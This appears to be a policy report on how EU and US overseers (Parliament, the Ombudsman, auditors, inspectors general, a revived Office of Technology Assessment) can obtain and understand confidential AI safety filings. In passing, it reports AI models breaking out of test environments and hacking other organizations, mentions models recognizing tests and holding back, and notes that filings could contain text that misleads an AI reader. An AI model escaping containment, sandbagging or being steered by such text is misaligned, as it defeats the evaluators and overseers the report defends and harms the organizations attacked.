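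If the Commission refuses to give Parliament information, the presidents of the two institutions try to reach an agreement. If they fail, Parliament's president sets a deadline, the Commission states its final position in writing, and Parliament can go to court. Developers cannot veto disclosure to Parliament, though both institutions must respect business secrecy. Foreign governments can veto disclosure of information that originates with them, so if CAISI shared its test results with the AI Office, the US government could stop the Commission from passing them to Parliament.

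In a draft letter, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents national governments, objected to several parts of the agreement, including the transfer of classified information to Parliament, and reserved the right to sue.

### The budget and committees of inquiry

Each year Parliament decides whether to grant the Commission discharge, a formal approval of how it has spent the budget. For this decision, the chair of the responsible committee can request any information necessary for supervising the budget, and the Commission must supply it. The chair could reasonably ask what the AI Office's safety staff do and how many filings each handles, but it would be harder to argue that the committee needs a model's scores on hacking tests.

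Refusing discharge has no direct legal consequence, but it can do great political damage. Parliament refused discharge for the 1996 accounts, and the whole Commission resigned in March 1999 after a report on fraud and mismanagement. Parliament can also dismiss the Commission by a two-thirds vote, but that is too drastic a response to one neglected file.

Parliament can better examine neglect through a committee of inquiry, which investigates alleged breaches of EU law or maladministration. A quarter of Parliament's members can request one, but the full Parliament decides whether to set it up. The committee can ask for documents and witnesses, but the Commission chooses which officials to send, and they speak on its instructions. The Commission can also withhold documents on grounds of secrecy, and the committee can't punish anyone who refuses its requests.

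Such a committee can still identify failures by the Commission. In 2017, the inquiry that followed the Volkswagen emissions scandal concluded that the Commission had failed to follow up evidence from its own scientists that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. This failure resembles the case of the unanswered warning. But the committee began work only after American regulators had exposed Volkswagen in 2015, several years after the scientists' tests, and it complained that the Commission was slow to hand over documents.

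### The Ombudsman

Anyone living in the EU can complain to the European Ombudsman, whom Parliament elects to investigate maladministration. Complainants do not need to have been harmed, and the Ombudsman can also open an inquiry without a complaint. EU institutions must supply the information the Ombudsman requests, though extra security rules apply to classified documents.

In September 2025 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into how the Commission supervises the private bodies that write Europe's AI standards. Her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, lists documents for inspection, including any interim reviews of draft standards, and gives the Commission a month to produce them. The Ombudsman does not show the complainant any document that the Commission considers confidential unless the Commission agrees.

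An inspection by the European Ombudsman can lead to disclosure even without an order. In 2023 an organization asked the Commission for its trade department's papers on the proposed AI Act, and the Commission withheld all or part of four documents. The Ombudsman's staff read them and met officials, who said they would release more because sensitive trade talks had progressed. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access* records that the Commission released more in September 2024, 17 months after the original request.

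Anjinho's other AI inquiries have also concerned policy, not filings. Bertuzzi's *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of Parliament, complained that the code of practice lets developers omit information about energy use that the Act requires. Anjinho opened the resulting inquiry on February 19, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). In The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, she listed that inquiry, the one on standards and a third on experts who use AI to assess applications for EU funding. Campaign groups also prepared a complaint in June 2025 about conflicts of interest among the consultancies that helped with the code, Euronews (2025) reported.

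The Ombudsman may still be the overseer best placed to deal with the unanswered warning. The analyst could go to the Ombudsman directly. EU staff rules protect officials who report serious failures of duty to certain outside bodies, including the Ombudsman, if they have first told their own institution or the EU's anti-fraud office and given it time to act. The Ombudsman could then compare the filing with the memo and publish a finding of maladministration that left out the technical details. But the Commission would not have to accept the finding, and the Ombudsman's last resort is a special report to Parliament.

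### The Court of Auditors

The European Court of Auditors, which is not a judicial body, audits the EU's income and spending and assesses whether programmes work. The treaties require EU institutions to give it any document it needs for its task. In 2020 it published an audit of how the Commission detects and handles merger and antitrust cases, which also depend on companies' secrets. It could examine the AI Office in the same way. Its 2024 report on AI dealt mainly with investment, and at the time the office had not yet received any filings under the Act.

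Auditors can't always enforce their right to documents. For a 2022 report on the purchase of Covid-19 vaccines, they asked the Commission for records of the preliminary talks on its largest contract, with Pfizer, and received none. They reported this publicly, which embarrassed the Commission, but they still didn't get the records. The auditors might have the same trouble getting records if a commissioner and a developer had settled a safety warning in private.

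### Requests from the public

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to request the Commission's documents. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm public security, and no public interest can override that exception. All three exceptions might apply to a Model Report. As in the United States, officials must still release any part of a document that no exception covers, which might include filing dates.

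EU courts have let officials presume, without examining each document, that releasing certain files would do harm, such as those from merger and cartel cases. It is unsettled whether the same presumption applies to AI filings. The best precedent for openness is *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), in which a drug company tried to stop the EU's medicines agency from releasing a clinical trial report. The Court of Justice held that no general presumption protected such reports and allowed the release. Companies use AI Model Reports, like trial reports, to show a regulator that a product is safe enough, but a description of a model's hacking abilities could be much more useful to a criminal than a trial report.

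The procedure is also slow. The European Parliament's *Public access to documents* (2026), a resolution adopted on March 10, notes that the Commission missed the legal time limits in 85% of the cases reviewed and was more than 60 working days late in 60%. Parliament complained that people who are refused documents can only go to the Ombudsman, whose recommendations are not binding, or to court, which is expensive. It called for an independent body to review how EU institutions classify documents, but the resolution does not bind the Commission.

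One of the cases in the resolution concerned text messages between the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Pfizer's chief executive. A journalist requested them in May 2021, and the Commission said it had none. The Ombudsman found maladministration in 2022. In May 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, ruled that the Commission had not plausibly explained why it didn't have the messages. The court therefore annulled the Commission's decision, but it could not recover any messages that no longer existed.

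### What the EU courts could order

The Court of Justice can review a fine that the Commission imposes on a developer and may cancel, reduce or increase it, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Under the July implementing regulation, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can then normally read the unredacted documents in the Commission's file, but they have no right to see the Commission's internal papers. The developer would therefore probably not see the analyst's memo unless it sued and the judges ordered the Commission to produce it.

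A failure to act is harder to challenge in court, as it is in the United States. In *Star Fruit v Commission* (1989), a Belgian banana trader wanted the Commission to take France to court over French import rules. The Court of Justice held that the Commission was free to decide whether to bring such a case and that the trader could not sue it for failing to do so. A citizen worried about an AI model would probably be unable to sue either. The Act gives one group of outsiders, companies that build their own products on a developer's model, a right to complain to the AI Office. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the company that complained before closing them.

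National governments and Parliament do not have to show that they were harmed to sue the Commission for failing to act, but they must identify something the law required it to do. Sweden won such a case in 2015, when the General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by missing a 2013 deadline for defining which chemicals disrupt human hormones. The AI Act says that the Commission "may" evaluate a model or open proceedings, and it sets no deadline for answering filings, so a government that sued over the unanswered warning would have much less to rely on.

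### The scientific panel

The AI Act also creates a panel of up to 60 independent experts. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the Commission then decides whether to use its powers. The panel has more technical knowledge than any of the other bodies, but it advises the office rather than inspecting it, and the Commission selects its members.

A panel member who wants information from a developer must be the rapporteur, the person leading a particular task, and must have the support of at least a third of the panel, which is 20 experts when all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then judges whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, the Commission "may" ask the developer for the information, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*.

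Springlex's *Article 17 Conditions for granting access to the received documentation or information* (2025) allows only the rapporteur and the experts contributing to the task to see the received documents, for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use them solely for the stated purpose and describe how the experts will keep them confidential. The office can refuse access if that description gives it reason to foresee a security or confidentiality risk.

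That is a reasonable way to protect a developer's secrets, but it gives the office a say at every stage. Article 17 also covers only documents that the Commission requests at the panel's prompting. It gives the experts no right to search filings that the office already holds or to read its staff's memos. If the office had ignored a Model Report, the panel could ask for the information again and discover the danger, but it would first need a reason to suspect that model.

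The Commission must also consult the AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, before it evaluates a model. National governments should therefore learn of planned evaluations, but they would hear nothing if the office decided not to evaluate a model.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents that summer in which their models broke out of test environments and hacked other organizations. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

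The companies may argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about this. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Opening an investigation might reduce what Parliament can see. Annex II of the framework agreement does not apply to infringement procedures or competition cases until the Commission has made a final decision or a court has ruled. In EU usage, an "infringement procedure" normally means a case against a member state, so a committee chair could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover a case against an AI company. The Commission could reply that the exclusion exists to protect unfinished investigations, and that this reason applies equally to a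 case against a company. The agreement does not mention the AI Act, so Parliament might have to go to court to settle the question. A chair who wants to read the companies' replies would have a stronger claim before formal proceedings begin.

Meanwhile, a member could use a written question to ask the Commission whether and when OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, and what the office did before it wrote to the company in October. If the code of practice's five-day deadline covered the breach, OpenAI should have reported it during the summer.

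## Whether an administration can remove or obstruct its overseers

An overseer with full legal access to an agency's files can still do little if the administration removes or obstructs it. American administrations have dismissed overseers, refused them records, left them without money or members, and pressured their investigators. None of the best-documented cases concerns AI, but some involve bodies that now take part in the federal AI reviews.

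### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those of all but two cabinet departments. One was Robert Storch of the Defense Department, whose office oversees the NSA. Each of the 17 received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Their departments then cut off their access to offices, devices and networks.

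Trump had given Congress neither the 30 days' notice nor the detailed reasons that the Inspector General Act requires. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Congress added the requirement to give detailed reasons in 2022 because Trump had dismissed two inspectors general in 2020 and said only that he had lost confidence in them.

Eight of the inspectors general sued. FEDmanager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General* reported that on September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes called the violation "obvious" but refused to reinstate them. They had to show irreparable harm to be reinstated, and she held that losing 30 days of work did not qualify (Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025)). Even if she had reinstated them, Trump could have dismissed them again after giving proper notice.

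Reyes did not decide whether the notice rule is constitutional. She paused the case until the Supreme Court had ruled on a related dispute, and in July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The inspectors general may still receive back pay.

Thirty days' notice of a dismissal can matter a great deal to Congress, even if it may matter little to the inspector general's career. In the case of the unanswered warning, an inspector general who knew that dismissal was coming could send a seven-day letter, which the agency's head would have to pass to Congress before the thirty days ended. Dismissal by an email that takes effect at once removes that chance. Administrative leave could also remove it, and Reyes thought the inspectors general might be placed on leave if she reinstated them.

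Trump could also choose their successors, subject to the Senate's consent. By May 2025 he had nominated people for four of the plaintiffs' posts, including Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, at the Labor Department.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In the related dispute, Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. He fired her over policy differences, although the law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that this protection was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld it. The president must now be able to dismiss at will the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, for example by making binding rules or suing companies.

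A president can dismiss an inspector general for any reason, provided that Congress first gets notice and an explanation. Inspectors general never had the protection that Slaughter lost, so the ruling does not directly strike down this notice rule. But the administration can still use the Court's reasoning, because the majority quoted James Madison's view that Congress "has no right to diminish or modify" the president's executive power, and a waiting period arguably diminishes it. The inspectors general can cite the majority's distinction between executive power and powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress legislate, though they don't fit that description perfectly because they also subpoena companies and investigate crimes. The notice rule probably has a fair chance of surviving. A law that let the president dismiss an inspector general only for misconduct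 would be much harder to defend.

It is also unclear which lower-ranking officials the ruling covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not say whether the president can directly remove "inferior officers", who work under a more senior appointee. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), called some of the majority's language "exceptionally broad" and thought it could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees.

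A federal judge in New York has since resisted that reading. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Furman (2026) considered the case of Maurene Comey, a career prosecutor whom officials fired in an email that cited the president's constitutional powers. He rejected the argument that civil service protections unlawfully limit those powers, according to Wagner (2026), in *Judge*. Most people who work for inspectors general are also career civil servants, so if the decision stands, a president could replace an inspector general overnight but not the staff who had read the files.

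Those employees would normally have to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the president can now remove. The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to hear a case brought by a board member Trump had fired (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*).

### The constitutional argument

The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single president. The framers had seen state governors share power with councils, and wanted voters to know whom to blame when something went wrong. A president needs subordinates to run the government, but can't fairly be blamed for those who ignore orders and can't be fired. The majority in *Slaughter* argued that the First Congress accepted this reasoning in 1789, when it set up the first departments. It added that officials outside the president's control are still subject to politics, because they often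 end up taking direction from Congress.

This argument is strong when the overseer is inside the executive branch. If an inspector general used the office's powers carelessly, or to help a political party, and the president couldn't intervene, voters would have no way to correct it. Congress could also still use its own committees and GAO for oversight if the president removed an inspector general.

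Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the three dissenters that the Constitution contains nothing specific about removal, that early American writers disagreed about it, and that Congress has been creating independent agencies since 1887.

A narrower reply applies only to overseers. A trade commissioner makes decisions that the president might want to make differently, but an inspector general who reports an ignored warning leaves every decision about it to others. The president can reject the report and defend the agency in public. But if the president dismisses the inspector general before the report exists, voters never learn that there was anything to judge. The need for one responsible president is therefore a good reason to let presidents overrule overseers, but not to let them dismiss overseers without warning or explanation. The notice rule addresses both concerns, because the president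 still decides and Congress has time to ask what the inspector general was working on.

### Refusing records

In 2010 the FBI began withholding some records from the Justice Department's inspector general, including grand jury testimony, wiretap material and credit reports. The Inspector General Act entitled the inspector general to access "all records", but the FBI argued that other laws restricted access to these. In July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, largely agreed, concluding that the Act's wording was too general to override the more specific restrictions.

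The inspector general, Michael Horowitz, could still get most of the material, but sometimes only if the department officials he was supposed to examine decided that his review would help them do their own jobs. Congress had tried to settle the matter in a spending bill, but the department's lawyers found that wording too vague as well. In December 2016 Congress passed the Inspector General Empowerment Act, which created today's rule that only a law expressly naming the inspector general can limit access. The act fixed the problem in law, but it came six years after the first refusals.

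A deadline can fail in a similar way. In August 2019 an intelligence official complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent, and gave it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence. The law gave Maguire seven days to forward an urgent complaint to the intelligence committees. He consulted the White House and the Justice Department instead. The Office of Legal Counsel then advised that the complaint did not qualify as urgent because it did not concern an intelligence activity under the director's authority.

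Atkinson disagreed, and on September 9 he told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. The House committee issued a subpoena four days later, the dispute became public, and the administration handed over the complaint on September 25. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

The committees got the complaint because Atkinson could tell them about it without the director's approval. If Maguire alone had been allowed to contact Congress, members might never have known there was a complaint to subpoena.

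### An oversight board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews secret counterterrorism programmes. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). In January 2025 Trump removed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, just as the Democratic chair was due to leave. That left only one member, Republican Beth Williams. The Record explained that without a quorum the board could not open or close projects, although its staff could continue work members had already approved.

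In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, a former presiding judge of the secret surveillance court, declared the removals "null and void" in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling in July. The appeal depends partly on whether Congress ever restricted the president's power to remove members, since the board's statute gives them six-year terms but doesn't list grounds for dismissal. The appeals court then put the case on hold to wait for the decision in *Slaughter* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). The case was still pending in November 2026, when James (2026) urged the judges to side with the members in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. Even if the members win, LeBlanc and Felten have missed most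 of the past two years' work.

The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board kept publishing, and in April 2026, while Congress was deciding whether to renew Section 702, they issued the board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which lists Williams as the only member. The report largely praised the programme, and civil liberties groups questioned its findings, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The staff may well have been right about the programme, but no Democratic member remained to check their reasoning or publish a dissent, and the programme's supporters could still cite the board's name.

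A president who dislikes an overseer can produce this result without dismissing anyone, by waiting for terms to end and nominating nobody. The board also lost its quorum in 2017, through departures. The Intercept (2017) found that members had hurried to finish several classified reports first, including one on the CIA. The CIA had no Senate-confirmed inspector general from early 2015 until mid-2021, a gap that began under President Obama and lasted through Trump's first term.

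The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules as one way for Congress to restrain regulators after *Slaughter*, because the Senate could stop an agency from acting by refusing to confirm new members. The same rule would weaken an overseer, because vacancies that left it without a quorum would stop its inspections.

An administration can also obstruct its overseers by withholding their funding. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that supports inspectors general across the government, and several of their websites went offline. The office released some of the money after Republican senators objected.

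### The CIA's search of Senate computers

When the Senate Intelligence Committee studied CIA interrogation, its staff had to read the agency's records on a CIA computer network. The agency had agreed not to access the staff's part of the network. In January 2014, CIA officials searched that part after they came to suspect that the staff had obtained an internal review the agency had not meant to share. The CIA's acting general counsel also referred the staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. In March, Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, told the Senate that she saw the referral as a possible attempt to intimidate the staff.

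CIA director John Brennan denied that the agency had hacked Senate computers. But in July CIA inspector general David Buckley found that five employees, two of them lawyers, had improperly gained access to the staff's files or arranged for others to do so. The agency had also searched some of the staff's emails. Buckley found no factual support for the accusation of crimes, and reported that three technical employees had shown a "lack of candor" in interviews. Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody, and a review board that Brennan appointed recommended no punishment.

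The committee published its findings that December despite the pressure. Its staff had a powerful senator to defend them, which an auditor at a small agency might not have. They also had help from an overseer inside the CIA who could question the agency's employees. A committee would run the same risk if its staff had to read AI filings on the computers of the agency that holds them.

### How exposed each overseer is

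| Overseer | Dismissal | Refusal of records | Loss of money or members | Pressure on staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | The president can't dismiss members | High, because enforcing a subpoena is slow | Low, because Congress sets its own budget | Moderate where staff need clearances or agency computers |
| GAO | Only Congress can remove its head | High for intelligence and White House records | Congress controls its budget, but the president nominates its head | Moderate, for the same reasons |
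| Federal judges | Only by impeachment | Low once a case is under way, but the government may omit facts | Low, because Congress can't cut their pay | Low |
| Inspectors general | The president can dismiss them, with notice | Low by law, except where a secretary can block an inquiry | High, through vacancies and budgets | High, because staff work for the executive branch |

Inspectors general have better access to confidential information than congressional committees or GAO do, but an administration can remove them more easily. The European Ombudsman comes closer to having both good access and protection from removal, because only the EU's Court of Justice can dismiss the Ombudsman, at Parliament's request.

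GAO's protection may face an indirect challenge. The administration is trying to remove Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office within the Library of Congress, and has asked the D.C. Circuit to let it do so while she sues (Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*). If the court treats the library as part of the executive branch, officials might make the same argument about GAO. The argument would be weaker there, because GAO does not regulate the public and the law gives Congress the power to remove its head.

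### Cases that will test the safeguards

Reyes's next ruling should show whether breaking the notice rule has any consequences. If she awards back pay, ignoring the rule will cost the government some money, though probably not enough to deter a determined president. If the government persuades the courts that the rule is unconstitutional, Congress might not learn of a dismissal until after it happens.

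Birle (2026) reports in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that the D.C. Circuit heard argument on November 17 over the removal of members of two little-known boards. A decision for the members would show that some protection from removal survives *Slaughter*. Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge* reported that the full Federal Circuit, another appeals court, has agreed to decide whether the president can dismiss immigration judges at will. If the judges lose because they are inferior officers, senior officials in an inspector general's office may be vulnerable to dismissal too.

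A more direct test would come if an inspector general audited the federal AI reviews, or if the new committee chairs demanded the agencies' files in 2027. If an inspector general published a critical audit and kept the job, that would be good evidence that the safeguards work. If the president instead dismissed the inspector general with a notice that cited only priorities, and Congress did nothing, the 2022 amendment would look nearly worthless. A year without dismissals would be harder to interpret, because inspectors general who fear for their jobs may avoid such audits.

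## Whether overseers can understand what they are shown

An overseer that stays in office and obtains a confidential filing still has to understand it. The people entitled to read these filings are mostly politicians, lawyers and auditors. The filings contain results from model evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves.

Overseers may lack technical expertise, security clearances or access to the model, and hiring more experts addresses only the first of these. Some have no staff who can read an evaluation and spot its weaknesses. Others have such staff, but those staff lack the clearance to see a classified evaluation. Even skilled staff with clearances may be unable to test an agency's claim independently, because they have no access to the model.

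Members of Congress can see classified information without a clearance, but their staff need one, and the executive branch decides who gets one. Congress therefore needs the executive's permission to use its own experts on classified matters.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own technical agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It created the office in 1972, when Representative Charles Mosher complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies' experts. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the office and chose its director. A committee chair could request a study, including on behalf of the senior minority member. Staff consulted outside experts and interested groups, hired contractors for some of the research, and set out options without recommending one.

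According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office produced about 750 assessments and other papers. Congress capped the office's permanent staff at 143 during the office's last decade, and its annual budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995. Executive agencies had to give the office information on request, and its board could issue subpoenas by majority vote. The law barred the office from running laboratories or test facilities, but it could pay others to do technical work.

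One OTA study shows that such an office can give Congress an independent technical opinion on a secret programme, but can make enemies among the programme's supporters by doing so. In 1984 OTA published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter, later the defense secretary, questioned President Reagan's plans for missile defence in space. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper and OTA refused, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). Experts from the missile defence programme disputed the paper's accuracy, but three reviewers chosen by OTA's director commended it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of political bias and of disclosing highly sensitive information.

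Republicans closed OTA after they won control of Congress, as part of a plan to shrink the legislative branch. They mainly argued that other bodies, including GAO and the Congressional Research Service, could do the same work. Critics also said that OTA was slow, since some reports took 18 months or more. The Federation of American Scientists says OTA closed because too few members ever used it. These explanations are compatible, because a member who never used OTA had little reason to defend it.

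In 2018 Congress commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that studies how government works, to review the scientific advice Congress receives. In 2019 the academy recommended that Congress strengthen GAO and the Congressional Research Service and create a small office under a science adviser, who would help committees recruit experts. It did not evaluate reviving OTA, partly because Congress had declined to revive it for more than two decades, so the omission was a judgement about politics rather than about whether OTA had worked.

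The 1972 law is still in force, so Congress could reopen OTA by funding it and appointing a new board. In 2019, the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final spending law left the money out. On October 29, 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology, according to Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create* (2026). Three weeks later, R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026) asked congressional leaders to restart OTA. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimated in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that an equivalent might now cost close to $100 million a year.

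### Technical staff today

GAO now does much of OTA's former work. Its science and technology team had 49 staff in 2019 and expected to have 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). In 2023 and 2024, GAO gave congressional offices technical advice on AI at least 67 times, sometimes within a day. It has also published assessments of how companies develop generative AI. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists a study on AI for cybersecurity among GAO's finished and continuing studies.

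GAO says it has substantially closed the gaps the academy found. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

GAO as a whole is also shrinking. Its budget request for 2027 would pay for 3,210 staff, about 10% fewer than in late 2024. Its acting head told a House hearing that departures had hit the information technology group "particularly hard", according to FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures*. In May the House Appropriations Committee approved a funding bill over the opposition of its Democrats, who estimated that the bill would eliminate more than 1,000 GAO jobs. GAO might protect its scientists from these cuts, but they rely on other auditors who know how agencies work.

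The Congressional Research Service had 543 employees in 2019 to cover every subject Congress deals with, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. It explains policy and law to members, as in its 2026 report on controlling advanced AI, but does not audit agencies. Fellowship programmes supply some of the missing technical staff. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Transformer reports that some critics object that such programmes too often have links to the technology industry. Fellows usually leave after a year or two, so the person who read a filing may be gone before the agency answers questions about it.

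Several European parliaments kept offices like OTA. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs the German parliament's office, which published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT appeared. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology has a small staff, helped by doctoral students on fellowships. It published a briefing on AI's policy implications in January 2024. The European Parliament has a panel of members that commissions studies, including one in 2020 on how data protection law applies to AI. These bodies mostly explain published research. They can prepare legislators to question a regulator, but they do not inspect its confidential files.

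### Evidence of a gap

No survey appears to have tested whether legislators or their staff can interpret a model evaluation. Indirect evidence suggests many would struggle. The academy found that the number of congressional committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. It also cited a 2016 survey in which senior staff said that members lacked the time and resources to understand policy. The American Institute of Physics reported that staff interviewed for the review wanted a "standing roster of experts" to replace the contact lists that individual offices kept.

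On April 16, 2026, soon after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes members asking about pornographic deepfakes, energy use, government workers' use of chatbots and whether AI might destroy humanity. Several members worried about Mythos's hacking abilities, but the account mentions no one asking how those abilities had been measured. News reports tend to feature dramatic questions, and a broad roundtable is a poor place for technical ones. Still, members who are worried about a model but don't ask how it was tested will find it hard to challenge an agency's assurances about it.

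### Reading a claim about cyberattacks

Suppose that an agency has tested an unreleased model and tells a committee that it "does not meaningfully assist" a cyberattack. A competent reader would ask:

- Which version of the model did the agency test, and had the developer removed its safeguards?
- Did the model attack a simple practice target, or a realistic network with people defending it?
- Did it have the tools that a real attacker would give it, such as internet access and software for scanning networks?
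- How many attempts did it get, and how much time and computing power for each?
- Did specialists try to improve its performance, for example with better instructions, extra training or several copies working together?
- Did anyone check whether the model had recognized the test and held back?
- Whom did the agency think the model might assist, a beginner or an experienced hacker?
- How much help would have counted as meaningful, and did the agency decide this before it saw the results?

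The number of attempts can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the model attacked a test network ten times and failed every time. If its true success rate is 3% and the attempts are independent, it would still fail all ten about 74% of the time. A criminal who ran it 100 times would have about a 95% chance of breaking in at least once. An accurate agency report of ten failures would therefore not show that the model was safe.

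Overseers who are told that a model "does not meaningfully assist" beginners also need to know what threshold the agency used for "meaningfully". Suppose the agency asked 20 beginners to break into a network with the model's help and 20 others to try without it. Five succeeded with the model and two without it. The agency could truthfully say that the difference was not statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time. But the trial was too small to show whether the model made no difference or more than doubled a beginner's chances, and overseers who saw only the agency's conclusion would not know that.

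After getting answers, the reader should ask for a random selection of the model's recorded attempts. These might show that the model failed because test software crashed, or that it stopped one step short of success. The European code of practice already requires developers to send the AI Office random samples from each relevant evaluation, and a committee could ask an agency for the same. A committee that doubted the records themselves would need someone else to repeat the test.

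### Ways to supply the missing expertise

One technically trained person on a committee's staff could have asked every question on that list. In-house experts know what the committee is investigating and can follow up during a hearing, when an outside adviser may be absent. But the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, lists 15 congressional committees with a role in AI policy. If each hired its own specialists, they would compete for the same few people, and AI companies can pay those people far more.

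A shared technical body would spread the cost. GAO already helps committees prepare for hearings and has drafted questions for witnesses. It has also arranged independent tests. For a 2023 report, it bought 12 brands of prenatal supplements and had an accredited laboratory analyse them, and 11 did not fully match their labels. GAO could test a public AI model in a similar way, but it can't buy an unreleased one. Congress would have to give it access to the model, or require the agency to run a GAO-designed test while GAO staff watched.

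A new OTA could do this too, if Congress let it run tests or pay a secure laboratory to run them. Its old pace would be too slow for a federal review that lasts up to 30 days, since a study could take 18 months. GAO seems the better choice for urgent work because it already has staff, relationships with committees and a right to see agency records. A revived OTA would be more useful for questions that take longer to study, such as which evaluations deserve legislators' trust.

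Outside advisers with clearances could supply expertise that a committee needs only occasionally, such as in biological weapons. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the US executive branch on classified problems since 1960. An overseer's advisers would have to disclose their financial interests, because many AI specialists work for a developer, own its shares or hope to join it. The overseer should also choose its advisers itself, since the agency could leave its best-informed critics off any list it supplied.

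AI tools could help a small staff read many filings. A model could compare a developer's latest report with its previous one, flag any test that had disappeared, and check whether each result included the number of attempts. GAO's strategy for its own use of AI requires people to review any AI-generated content that informs an audit and to ground it in sources they can verify. That rule would be essential here because a filing could contain text that misleads the model reading it, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. The overseer would also have to run the model on a secure computer, and should not rely only on a model made by the company that submitted the filing.

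### Nuclear weapons and banks

If generalists can oversee nuclear weapons, they should be able to oversee AI, though some people think this asks too much of them. Most legislators who oversee nuclear weapons can't design one, and few who oversee bank regulators could value a complicated derivative. They ask whether officials followed the rules, call witnesses who disagree, and judge whose answers make sense.

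The objection is right about many failures of oversight. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, GAO reported within two months that supervisors had found weaknesses at the bank but had not acted forcefully enough in time. GAO's auditors could discover this without running the bank themselves. A generalist could likewise establish that an AI agency had received a warning and never answered it.

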